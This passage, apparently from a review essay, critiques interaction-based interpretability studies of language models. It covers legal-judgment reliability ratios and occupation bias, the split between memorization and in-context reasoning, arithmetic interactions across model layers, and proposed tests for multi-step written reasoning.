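It is also unclear whether the model is biased against volunteers and programmers in any legal sense. The answer "Not mentioned" isn't a lesser charge and may only mean that the text doesn't name a charge. The three occupations for which the answer stayed "Robbery" are all connected with law, so they may have made the prompt look more like a legal question.

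The other examples of occupation bias are milder. BAI-Law's answer was "Robbery" for all five occupations, although the effect of the occupation alone fell from 0.29 for a judge to 0.11 for a policeman. In a theft case, SaulLM's answer changed from "Larceny" to "Theft" when the defendant was a programmer instead of a lawyer, but those are two names for much the same offence.

### From unreliable effects to unsound judgments

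A low ratio doesn't show that the wrong phrases determined a judgment, because unreliable effects can nearly cancel out, as the three listed effects of Bob's acts do.

A more direct test would be to mask all of Bob's phrases together and measure how much the score of "Assault" changes. The change equals the sum of every AND effect that includes at least one of these phrases and every OR effect that consists only of them. This would not require another model run, because the masked input is already among the 1,024. If the score barely changed, Bob's acts would have had little overall influence on the judgment of this case, however strong their individual effects.

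The comparison with chance for Andy and Bob can be extended to other cases. If n phrases include r relevant and f forbidden ones, and a model's effects have nothing to do with the labels, the expected reliable share is r/n for single phrases. For AND interactions of k phrases it is

[ C(n−f, k) − C(n−f−r, k) ] / C(n, k)

The first term counts the sets without a forbidden phrase, and the second removes those that have no relevant phrase either. Four of the published cases show how much the chance level varies:

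| Case | Relevant / forbidden phrases | Chance, single phrases | Chance, AND pairs | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy's axe, Bob's shovel | 4 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Punch and coma | 4 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Robbery of a judge | 3 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 81.4% | 78.9% |
| Fraud by a "cunning" defendant | 2 / 0 | 20% | 38% | 35.3% | 48.5% |

The models clearly favour the relevant phrases in the robbery case. BAI-Law's ratios are similar in the Andy and Bob case and the fraud case, but the fraud result is much better relative to chance because only two of the ten phrases in that case are relevant.

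The study gives no chance level for its averages, so "more than half unreliable" is hard to interpret. If four of a case's ten phrases were relevant, a model that weighted phrases without regard to relevance would score 40 percent for reliability on single phrases. On AND pairs, it would score 31 percent if four of the other six phrases were forbidden and 67 percent if none were. Researchers could calculate a baseline for each case by shuffling the labels among the ten phrases many times and recomputing the score each time.

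Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues count a phrase as relevant only if it is a direct reason for the charge, but the circumstances of an act can also matter legally. In common-law countries, a killing in the heat of a sudden quarrel may be manslaughter instead of murder, and the manner of an attack can be evidence of an intent to kill. In a stabbing case, "extremely violent" added 0.41 points to SaulLM's score for "First-degree Murder" and "viciously" added 0.22. Chen and colleagues count both effects as unreliable, though a prosecutor might well mention both facts in arguing for that charge.

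The fraud cases contain a plainer inconsistency. Deception is the core of fraud, and in one case "falsely claimed" counts as relevant and is SaulLM's strongest effect, at 4.09 points. But the way Chen and colleagues divide the effects in two other fraud cases shows that "false information" and "by falsely promising" don't count as relevant. "By falsely promising" added 0.84 or 0.60 points to SaulLM's score, depending on the defendant's occupation, and they counted all of it as unreliable.

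Other choices affect the ratio before anyone labels a phrase. Each time an emotional phrase or occupation inserted by the researchers takes one of the ten places, the ratio expected by chance falls.

Translation adds another difference between the two legal models. In a theft case, "greed" added 0.40 points to SaulLM's score. BAI-Law read the case in Chinese, where the corresponding words mean "the desire to steal", and they added 1.17 points to its score. Unsurprisingly, these words point more strongly to theft, and an intention to steal is arguably relevant to that charge.

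The study explains only correct judgments, apart from the occupation examples, so it can't show whether low ratios go together with errors. Such a link would be the most useful evidence that the ratio measures soundness. The only comparison available is not encouraging, because SaulLM's ratio in the robbery case was higher when it answered "Not mentioned" for the volunteer than when it answered "Robbery" for the judge.

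Chen and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They present the study as a "risk warning" rather than a benchmark, and acknowledge that they can't cover all kinds of cases or problematic phrases. They liken testing answers to checking whether outcomes are fair, and testing interactions to checking whether the procedure was fair.

The study's convincing examples, including the shovel, the stabbing and the judge who became a volunteer, are enough to support a warning. But the claim that over half of the interactions are unreasonable is about how common the problem is, so it needs the baseline and more consistent labels. The paper's appendix also proposes rewarding models during training for a high reliable ratio. That proposal needs the same evidence, and it would be wise to establish first that a higher ratio comes with better judgments.

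### Evidence from the models' answers

Other researchers have studied legal judgment by language models without using interactions, and some of their results support the idea that a correct answer can have poor grounds. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the four in the legal study. They gave it the facts of 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for a reasoned decision. The court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether it did so lawfully, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

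The model almost always went through all four steps. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how comprehensive each step was. The average scores for three prompts ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the model's predictions were right in only 77 to 82 percent of cases, and always answering "violation" would have been right in 77 percent. The quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct, with a correlation of 0.08. The sample was small, though, and nearly all the ratings were high, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

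Raina and colleagues call the reasoning shallow despite these ratings, mainly because of a closer reading of individual cases. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the model gave weight to a lower court's finding even though Turkey's constitutional court had overturned it. This error resembles the faults in the legal study because the model relied on text that should have carried little weight.

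In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four language models 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination and checked which legal provisions they mentioned. In criminal law, between 24.0 and 42.4 percent of the valid responses were correct but didn't mention the governing provision. The prompts didn't ask for provisions, so some models may have known the right one without mentioning it. Still, the results of both studies support Chen and colleagues' view that accuracy is a poor guide to a model's legal grounds.

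The evidence on irrelevant influences is more mixed. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, asked five models to set compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes, first with instructions to follow labour law and then with statistics about public opinion on social media. With the statistics, all five set amounts that were further from the courts' awards on average. The legal model farui-plus went from 85 to 287 percent above the awards, while DeepSeek V2.5 went only from 40 to 48 percent.

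The opinion statistics replaced the original judicial context in the prompt, so part of the change may come from losing that context. A few extreme awards may also dominate the averages. For workers in elementary occupations, farui-plus's awards went from 37 percent above the real ones to nearly 1,600 percent above them, but for service and sales workers its deviation shrank. Xie and colleagues found large differences between occupations, but they compared different cases rather than changing only the occupation in the same case. Their results therefore support the general finding that irrelevant material can sway a judgment more strongly than the finding about occupations.

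*LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, used GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault, varying facts such as the defendant's race and social status. The models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but they shared some of the jurors' biases, according to NYU Shanghai's summary of the study, *Large Language Models as Jurors*.

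Some models do ignore a legally irrelevant fact. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not.

Language models can also come close to human judges in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show why the models chose those sentences, since a model that gave the average sentence for the wrong reasons would do just as well.

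These experiments varied public opinion, precedent, or facts about the defendant, but not what a second defendant did, so they don't directly test the legal study's most worrying finding on models' answers. A direct test could keep Andy's acts the same, replace Bob's shovel with his fists or let Charlie survive Bob's attack, and check whether the model still outputs assault as Andy's charge.

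## Can interactions separate reasoning from recall?

A model can answer from facts in the prompt or from what it learned in training. An interaction shows which words affected the answer, but not which source the effect came from. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*. The study is early, and the models it used (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo) are now old.

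Lou and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reasoning have no clear boundary, partly because a model also has to memorize the rules by which it reasons. They therefore use a narrower distinction, which depends on dividing the prompt into a premise and a question. In their main example, the premise is "Caren works as a teacher" and the question is "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". The output score is the log-odds of "teacher". The question doesn't give Caren's job, so they attribute the model's response to the question alone to memory. They attribute the change when the premise is added to in-context reasoning.

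### Three parts of one interaction

Some of that change may depend on incidental wording. To separate this part, the researchers wrote nine more versions of each prompt, all of which should lead to the same answer as the original. In the example, two versions add irrelevant background ("and she likes singing"), two paraphrase the premise ("Caren teaches students"), and five give Caren another name.

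Let I(S|q) be the effect of a set of words S when the model receives only the question, and I(S|x) its effect in the original prompt. I(S|X) is its effect calculated from the average scores of all ten versions. The three parts are

J_f(S) = I(S|q), the foundational memorization effect

K(S) = I(S|X) − I(S|q), the in-context reasoning effect

J_c(S) = I(S|x) − I(S|X), the chaotic memorization effect

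The same formulas apply separately to AND and OR interactions. In an invented example, suppose "colleague" and "works" have a joint effect on "teacher" of 0.2 with the question alone, 0.9 in the original prompt and 0.8 in the average. The foundational part is then 0.2, the reasoning part is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the chaotic part is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. They add up to 0.9, the effect in the original prompt.

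Lou and colleagues base the formulas on two axioms. Condition dependence requires reasoning effects to vanish without the premise, so K(S) = 0 if the prompt consists of the question alone. Variable independence requires logically equivalent prompts to have the same foundational and reasoning effects. Only chaotic effects may then explain why one version's score differs from the average:

v(x) − v(X) = Σ J_c,AND(S) + Σ J_c,OR(S)

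To describe what the premise does to an interaction, they compare K with the combined memory effect, J = J_f + J_c. The premise enhances the interaction if J and K have the same sign. If the signs differ, it eliminates the interaction when K is no stronger than J, and reverses it when K is stronger. The first row below is the example just given, and the others are also invented:

| Question alone | Average of ten versions | Original prompt | J | K | Label |
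|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | enhanced |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | eliminated |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | reversed |

"Eliminated" is a strong word for any weakening of the memory effect, since a third of that effect remains in the second row. The labels also work badly for interactions that are close to zero without the premise. If K is 0.6, a memory effect of 0.01 makes the interaction "enhanced" and one of −0.01 makes it "reversed", though the premise creates nearly all of the interaction in both cases.

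### Shares of memory and reasoning

The researchers tested ten prompts, with ten words of each question as input variables. The ten versions and the question alone require 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 model runs per prompt. They then added up the strengths of the three parts over all salient interactions and calculated each part's share of the total:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
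| In-context reasoning | 39.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Standard deviation | 7.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Chaotic memorization | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Standard deviation | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Foundational memorization (the remainder) | 53.5% | 49.6% | 47.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the largest reasoning share, but ten prompts are too few to establish a ranking. Its lead over LLaMA-7B is 2.4 points, about the size of the standard error expected from these deviations. It is also unclear how the researchers masked words in GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they describe replacing a word's embedding, but outsiders could only send text to that model.

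Given only the question, the models had interactions of every order. Adding the premise mostly weakened the high-order interactions and strengthened or reversed a few low-order ones. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the models using the premise to filter out irrelevant memories.

High-order effects magnify small irregularities in the scores, but the low chaotic share makes it unlikely that these irregularities are the main reason the premise appeared to remove such effects. If the effects were only independent random errors, the foundational, reasoning and chaotic parts would each make up about a third of the total. However, the researchers didn't test an irrelevant premise, such as a sentence about the weather, so high-order effects might have weakened simply because the question no longer stood alone.

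Because the calculation also counts these removals as reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning share of 45.2 percent doesn't mean that reasoning supplied 45 percent of the support for its answers. If a premise exactly cancels a memory effect of 1, the calculation counts 1 point of memory and 1 point of reasoning, although their net effect on the answer is zero. A premise that cancelled every memory effect and added nothing would have a reasoning share of 50 percent.

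### The piano and the violin

In one prompt, Peter is a pianist and Emily is his apprentice, who practises with him every day. The prompt ends with "Emily plays the", and the model answers "piano". The words "Emily" and "plays" had a strong joint effect on that answer, and 76 percent of that effect was foundational memorization. Lou and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly associated "Emily plays" with the piano. When they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", the answer changed to "violin".

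Joshua Bell is a famous violinist, so the new name introduced another strong memorized association. The result shows that such an association can outweigh the premise, but it is weak evidence about the association with "Emily". "Violin" isn't plainly wrong either, since the real Joshua Bell plays it. A more informative test would keep "Emily" and make Peter a violinist. If the model still answered "piano", the association with "Emily plays" would be a good explanation.

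### What the definition counts as reasoning

The reasoning part is defined as a difference, so the three parts add up to the interaction's effect whatever the model does. The axioms don't determine what that difference means. One could move half of K into foundational memorization and still satisfy both axioms, since the moved half also vanishes without the premise and is the same for all ten versions. The researchers identify K with reasoning because they assume the question can only be answered by reasoning from the premise.

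A model can often use a premise without making an inference. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes induction circuits, groups of components inside a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of the word that followed it. In the example, the premise contains "works as a teacher" and the question ends with "works as a", so the model can produce the right answer by copying, even if it ignores that Emily and Caren are colleagues. Masking "works" in the question could disrupt the copying, so the contribution of copying would appear in interactions that depend on the premise and count as reasoning.

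Most of the ten prompts allow something similar. In five, the answer is a word from the premise, and in two more the premise contains a close variant ("cats" for "cat", "pianist" for "piano"). Only two require counting forward, to a month or a day of the week. Some of the inferences are also weak. For example, a teacher's colleague might be a school nurse, and someone who likes cakes might not eat the one on the table.

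Prompt versions treated as equivalent do not always have the same meaning. One original prompt says that Julia is having a birthday party and that Anna is leaving work early, and asks whom Anna plans to visit. Another version says that Julia has invited Anna, a connection the original leaves out. The model may have a good reason to respond differently, but the calculation attributes the difference to chaotic memorization.

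The researchers mask words only in the question because paraphrasing changes the words of the premise, and they need the same input variables in all ten versions to average an interaction over them. They therefore can't tell whether "teacher" in the premise interacted with "colleague" in the question, which is what one would most like to know about this inference.

Because the premise stays unmasked, the simplest kind of repetition counts as neither memory nor reasoning. If "teacher" in the premise raises the score of "teacher" even when all the question's input variables are masked, that increase is part of the fully masked score. But the fully masked score can differ between the ten versions, and when it does, the chaotic effects no longer add up exactly to the difference that the second axiom assigns to them.

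Searching separately for the division between AND and OR may distort the parts further, because the same scores can have two equally short descriptions, as in the earlier example of two independent words. If the search returns one description for the question alone and the other for the ten versions, subtracting one from the other produces a "reasoning effect" even if the premise changed no score.

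Reasoning can also be counted as memorization. A model that combines two facts it learned in training makes an inference, but under Lou and colleagues' definition the result is memorization if the question alone is enough to produce it.

### An experiment to separate inference from association

Adding a premise about another subject makes copying from the prompt a less reliable strategy. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama2-7B pairs of statements with invented names. For example, one statement placed a species in a genus, and the other placed that genus in a family. The model could usually name the species' family when the prompt contained only the relevant pair. When the researchers added a second pair about another species, the probability of the right family fell by half, and the wrong family became about equally likely. The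 relevant statements had raised the score of the right answer, but the model was guessing among the families in the prompt.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting pair largely fixed this, even for prompts with four distracting pairs. Guo and colleagues found a similar change inside a three-layer network they trained on the same kind of task. At first the network identified the possible final answers and guessed among them. Later it found the linking item in one layer and used that item to look up the answer in the next.

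Several of Lou and colleagues' prompts already contain a distraction. One version says that Caren works as a teacher and Tom as a doctor. But the researchers scored only "teacher" and averaged the results with those from the other versions, so we can't tell whether the score for "doctor" also rose.

To separate association from inference, one could keep both jobs in the premise and change only whose colleague Emily is. Let d be the log-probability of "teacher" minus that of "doctor". If d_C is its value when Emily is Caren's colleague and d_T its value when she is Tom's, then

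association = (d_C + d_T) / 2

link = (d_C − d_T) / 2

Suppose d_C is 1.5 and d_T is 0.9. The model prefers "teacher" in both cases, and association accounts for 1.2 points while the link accounts for only 0.3. If d_T were −1.1 instead, association would account for 0.2 points and the link for 1.3.

Researchers could calculate the link score for every masked version of the prompt and then find its AND interactions. When the name "Caren" or "Tom" in the question is masked, the two prompts are identical and the link score is zero, so every nonzero AND interaction must include that name. The premise's words could also be input variables, since this test doesn't require averaging over paraphrases. Researchers could reverse the order of the two jobs to check for a preference for the first or last one mentioned.

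Even a strong link might come from matching the name "Caren" and copying the job next to it. Changing "colleague" to "neighbour" would test this, because a neighbour's job is weak evidence of Emily's. If the link stayed equally strong, the model would not be using the relationship. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same general approach to mathematics problems. If a model works out its answers, they should change after a small edit that alters the meaning and stay the same after a paraphrase. Lou and colleagues' ten versions include only changes meant to preserve the answer.

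Newer models handle distractions in the prompt much better. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) mixed the relevant facts with 16 decoy chains of the same kind and replaced all the names with invented ones. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts correctly every time and three at least 94 percent of the time, without writing out any steps. When they had to recall two facts from training and combine them, they were right only 37 to 64 percent of the time, even though they knew each fact separately. We therefore can't assume that today's large models merely copy in short problems like Emily's.

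The doubt is more serious for the older models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of newly trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions. The prompt listed three people's birth years and matched each person with someone else born in the same year. Nearly all the models did little better than guessing when asked for the birth year of one of the matched people. The best was right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B are in the same size range, so a large reasoning share is weak evidence that they made inferences.

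Memory can also help a model reason from a text without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with fictitious ones while keeping the structure of the questions. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell by up to 15.7 percentage points, but the models rarely gave the correct answer for the original passage. If familiar names make a premise easier to use, Lou and colleagues' formula counts all of that help as reasoning.

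### Other ways to measure memory

Later studies mostly classify interactions in other ways. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) separates interactions that generalize to new data from those that don't, and Zhang and colleagues separate those that fine-tuning removes, preserves or creates. These categories don't require a definition of reasoning, but they don't replace the distinction Lou and colleagues wanted, because a memorized fact can also generalize to new data.

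Measuring memory directly requires access to the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used OLMo 2, whose training text is searchable. For each token in its answers, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and checked whether the more probable ones also followed the preceding words more often in the training text. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The correlation between probability and frequency was 0.81, which suggests that a familiar phrase had influenced the number. Such short-range memory was the dominant influence on up to 67 percent of wrong tokens.

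Researchers could use the same data to test Lou and colleagues' memory effects. If "Emily plays" favours "piano" because of memorization, "piano" should follow related phrases unusually often in the training text. A correlation would not prove that memory caused the answer, since common phrases are often correct as well.

Another approach changes the model's internal activity. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compares this activity on questions that mainly require reasoning and questions that mainly require memory. The difference gives a direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Doing so while four models answered questions reduced some of their reasoning errors. This is more direct evidence of a mechanism than a change in scores after adding a premise, but it depends on the researchers sorting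 the questions correctly. Researchers could combine the two methods by weakening the direction and checking whether what Lou and colleagues call reasoning effects shrink while the memory effects stay the same.

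## Does a multi-step answer break down into stable interactions?

Arithmetic is a useful test of reasoning because a model can't have memorized the answers to most problems with large numbers. Some problems also take more than one step. To answer "What is the sum of 7 and the product of 3 and 4?", one normally finds 12 first and then 19. A language model can calculate the 12 internally, as the prompt passes through its layers (the successive stages of calculation that produce each token), or it can write "3 × 4 = 12" and use that text when it continues.

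Researchers have followed interactions through a model's layers, but apparently not through the written steps of an answer. Chen and colleagues do, however, draw a conclusion about long chains of reasoning from their legal cases.

### Interactions inside the layers

Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, analysed seven language models on arithmetic problems. They wrote 6 templates for problems with one operator (such as addition) and two operands (the numbers), and 29 for problems with two operators and three operands.

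The log-odds of an answer are available only after the last layer. To see what happens earlier, Wen (2025) gives each layer l its own score:

v_l(x_T) = cos( f_l(x_T), f_l(x_N) )

Here f_l(x_T) is the vector of features the layer computes for the masked input x_T, and f_l(x_N) is the one for the full prompt. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual AND formula then gives every set of words an effect in every layer. A positive effect means the words together bring the features closer to those of the full prompt.

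The study distinguishes four types of interaction. The examples below come from the problem about 7, 3 and 4:

| Type | Words involved | Example | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | Numbers | "3", "4" | Success on two-operator problems |
| Operator | Words for operations | "sum", "product" | Success on two-operator problems |
| Operand-operator | Both | "product", "3", "4" | Success on one-operator problems |
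| Background | The remaining words | "What", "is" | Weakness on one-operator problems |

High-order interactions were also associated with success on one-operator problems. This is roughly as expected, because the answer depends on both the numbers and the operator. In a two-operator problem, "sum" and "product" together could help a model determine what to calculate first, before it uses the numbers. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, built a dataset that would be suitable for testing this idea. Its expressions have three operands and two operators, with varying order and parentheses. If operator interactions reflect the order of calculation, moving the parentheses should change those interactions.

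An operand interaction might indicate an intermediate result such as 12. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, found partial sums inside models solving three-operand problems. But two numbers can also jointly affect a layer's features before the model has calculated anything with them.

### What the similarity score can't show

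The full prompt always scores 1, whether the model's answer is right or wrong, because the formula compares the prompt with itself. The effects therefore explain how a layer comes to represent the prompt, and a layer can represent a problem well without solving it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. The operands of addition problems reached the position where the model produces its answer, but this was not enough to solve them.

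The cosine can also create interactions that the features don't have. Suppose a layer's features are (1, 0, 0) when both words of a two-word prompt are masked. The first word adds 1 to the second number and the other word adds 1 to the third, each regardless of the other:

| Words left in the prompt | Features | Score | AND effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | none |
| First word only | (1, 1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.24 |
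| Second word only | (1, 0, 1) | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | −0.06 |

The pair has an effect of −0.06 although the words act independently. With more words of this kind, every set of words gets an effect, including the set of all of them. Some of the high-order interactions in the study may therefore come from the score's formula. This affects comparisons between models less, since the same formula applies to all of them, but differences in their features may make the distortion larger in some models than in others.

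To compare types, Wen averages the effects of all the interactions of each type and divides the result by a normalization term. This is a reasonable way to measure how strongly a model responds to a typical combination, but it doesn't show which type matters most overall. The problem about 7, 3 and 4 has 13 words, of which three are numbers, two are operators and eight are background, so 255 sets contain only background words and three contain only operators. Even if the average effect of the operator sets were ten times as large, the background sets would still have more than eight times the total effect.

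A better score for this purpose would be based on the correct answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* reads an intermediate prediction from each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point, and tracks how highly the correct answer ranks. Researchers could use the log-odds of the correct answer in these predictions as the output score. An interaction's effect would then show how much its words had helped the model towards that answer by a given layer.

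Intervening in the layers would also help. Stolfo and colleagues (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured how strongly individual components affected the answers of GPT-J, another older model. For all four basic operations, the effect at the last token of the prompt spiked around layers 19 and 20. If operand-operator interactions are part of the calculation, they should change noticeably around those layers, and disabling the components there should weaken the interactions.

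### Training and LoRA

Seven models are a small sample for linking interactions to ability, especially since the models also differ in other ways. Wen and colleagues therefore also trained models on arithmetic problems and examined which interactions they encoded. This is a better comparison because the same model can go from failing to succeeding. For example, Stolfo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Pythia 2.8B on three-operand problems from 0.9 to 39.7 percent by fine-tuning it. But an interaction that grows during training may still be a by-product of the improvement.

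Wen and colleagues also use interactions to explain why LoRA is task-specific. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter trained for one task may improve another only slightly. Their explanation would be supported if the relevant interactions changed on the problems the adapter improves and stayed much the same on those it doesn't. A stronger test would be to scale the adapter's contribution up and down and check whether the interactions and accuracy change together.

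Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind, to make Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct reason in writing. It recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning benchmarks. The adapter's activity was about as interpretable as that of ordinary neurons, and parts of it responded specifically to reasoning behaviour. Researchers could check whether interactions change most at the tokens where such an adapter is active.

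### Many heuristics or one procedure?

Studies of a model's internal components show in more detail how it does arithmetic. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) identifies attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that focus on operands or operators. This is consistent with numbers and operators playing distinct roles, but it doesn't establish how a model combines them.

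Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that a small set of neurons did most of the computation in arithmetic problems. Each neuron used a simple heuristic, recognizing a pattern in the numbers and favouring the answers that match it. For 47 + 36, one heuristic might favour answers between 80 and 89 and another those ending in 3, and only 83 satisfies both. The researchers propose that models solve arithmetic by combining many such heuristics instead of following one general algorithm.

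Word-level interactions can't distinguish between these possibilities. If both heuristics need "47", "plus" and "36", their effects are combined in the same three-word interaction. A model that added the numbers column by column could have the same interaction too. The explanation would show which words have to be present but not how the model calculates the answer, as with the earlier program that counted words and squared the count.

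*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that models follow a structured procedure and don't merely apply heuristics. It presents evidence that separate groups of neurons produce the digits in different positions of the answer. By intervening on one group, the researchers could selectively change one digit. They found such groups across a range of models and tasks.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that also handles problems with days and months. Some clusters of its neurons work on remainders after division by 2 and others on remainders after division by 5, which together determine a number's last digit. For example, an odd sum that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3. The clusters can carry out an exact procedure together, though each seems like a heuristic on its own.

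There is also good evidence that models use a shortcut for addition that fails on some sums. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to account for carries from digits it hasn't written yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models look ahead by only one digit. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units carry. They do, and the answer is 402, but a model that looks ahead only to the tens can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

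The heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more, because the next column then leaves the carry undecided more often. With m numbers made up of random digits, this happens in (m − 1)/10 of cases (for up to ten numbers, and provided that there is a further column), or 10 percent for two numbers, 20 percent for three and 30 percent for four. A long sum has several places where it can happen.

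Interactions could reveal this shortcut if each digit were an input variable. For 147 + 255, one would score the first digit of the correct answer, 4. If the model looks ahead by only one digit, the units digits, 7 and 5, should not appear in any salient interaction. Scoring each answer digit separately would also connect interactions to the neuron groups in *Modular Arithmetic*, since disabling the group for one position should remove the interactions for that digit and leave the others.

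### Does long reasoning consist of local word patterns?

Chen and colleagues make a much broader claim than the arithmetic studies. They write that the essence of apparent long-chain reasoning is "simple interactions of local tokens to guess judgments". They also compare the models to a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Their evidence is that low-order interactions dominated in their legal cases.

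One of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. But the only prompt they describe, the one-word prompt for the two legal models, leaves no room for written reasoning. If DeepSeek received the same prompt, the experiment measured its judgments when it could not reason in writing.

The order of an interaction is also a poor measure of the number of reasoning steps. A program that reads ten prices one at a time and keeps a running total takes ten steps, but if the output score is the total, each price has its own effect and there are no interactions of order two or higher. A program that compares a ten-word sentence with a stored copy could produce an interaction of order ten in a single step. Even a low-order interaction may combine distant phrases, such as the first and last in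 a case.

Chen and colleagues use the sentence "this movie is not bad" to distinguish real composition from word counting. They argue that the interaction between "not" and "bad" shows that a model has understood the reversal. This interaction is only of order two, so a preference for low-order interactions can't show that a model works like a bag of words. Reordering the same words would test this more directly.

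Finding that every written step depends on only a few nearby words would not be evidence against long-chain reasoning. To add 4,738 and 2,156 on paper, one starts with 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. The next step is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Each step uses two digits and at most one carry, however long the numbers are. Written reasoning is useful partly because it breaks a problem into steps this small, so we should expect local interactions from a model that reasons well. To judge the reasoning, we need to check whether each step depends on the right words.

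A multi-step answer does not always break down into stable interactions. In the earlier study of OLMo 2, short familiar phrases were often the main influence on wrong tokens in written reasoning. This supports the narrower claim that local patterns cause many of the mistakes in written reasoning. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

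### How to test written steps

The output score in the legal study can cover an answer of any length, including a whole chain of reasoning, but the experimenter supplies the earlier answer tokens unchanged in every run. Suppose the problem is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many are left?", and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7". When the 7 is scored, the 12 is present no matter which parts of the problem are masked, so the score can't show how the 7 depends on the 12.

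Holding the written steps fixed can also make different models look the same. In the following invented scores for the answer "7", model A needs to write its steps down, while model B can also solve the problem without them:

| What remains in the text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem nor steps | 0 | 0 |
| Problem only | 1 | 6 |
| Written steps only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

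If the steps always remain, masking the problem leaves both models' scores at 6, even though the problem determined what they wrote. If the steps are never there, as in a prompt that demands a one-word charge, the problem has an effect of 1 in model A and 6 in model B, but these effects leave out the contribution of writing the steps.

A proper test would treat both the words of the problem and the written steps as input variables. It would score each step by the log-odds of its result, such as "12", given whichever of those words and earlier steps are left unmasked. Each step would then have its own interactions. In the example, the score for "12" should depend on "3" and "4", and the score for "7" should depend on the first step and "5".

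With separate scores, researchers could also look for interactions that persist from step to step. In column addition, the same kind of interaction, between two digits and a carry, should recur in every column. If a model's interactions involved digits from unrelated columns, or changed between columns for no apparent reason, that would be evidence of guessing. Repeating the test with other numbers would show whether the pattern comes from the procedure or is specific to one sum.

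For a short chain, this is affordable. With n input variables in the problem and K written steps before the final answer, the test takes

2^n + 2^(n+1) + … + 2^(n+K) = 2^n (2^(K+1) − 1)

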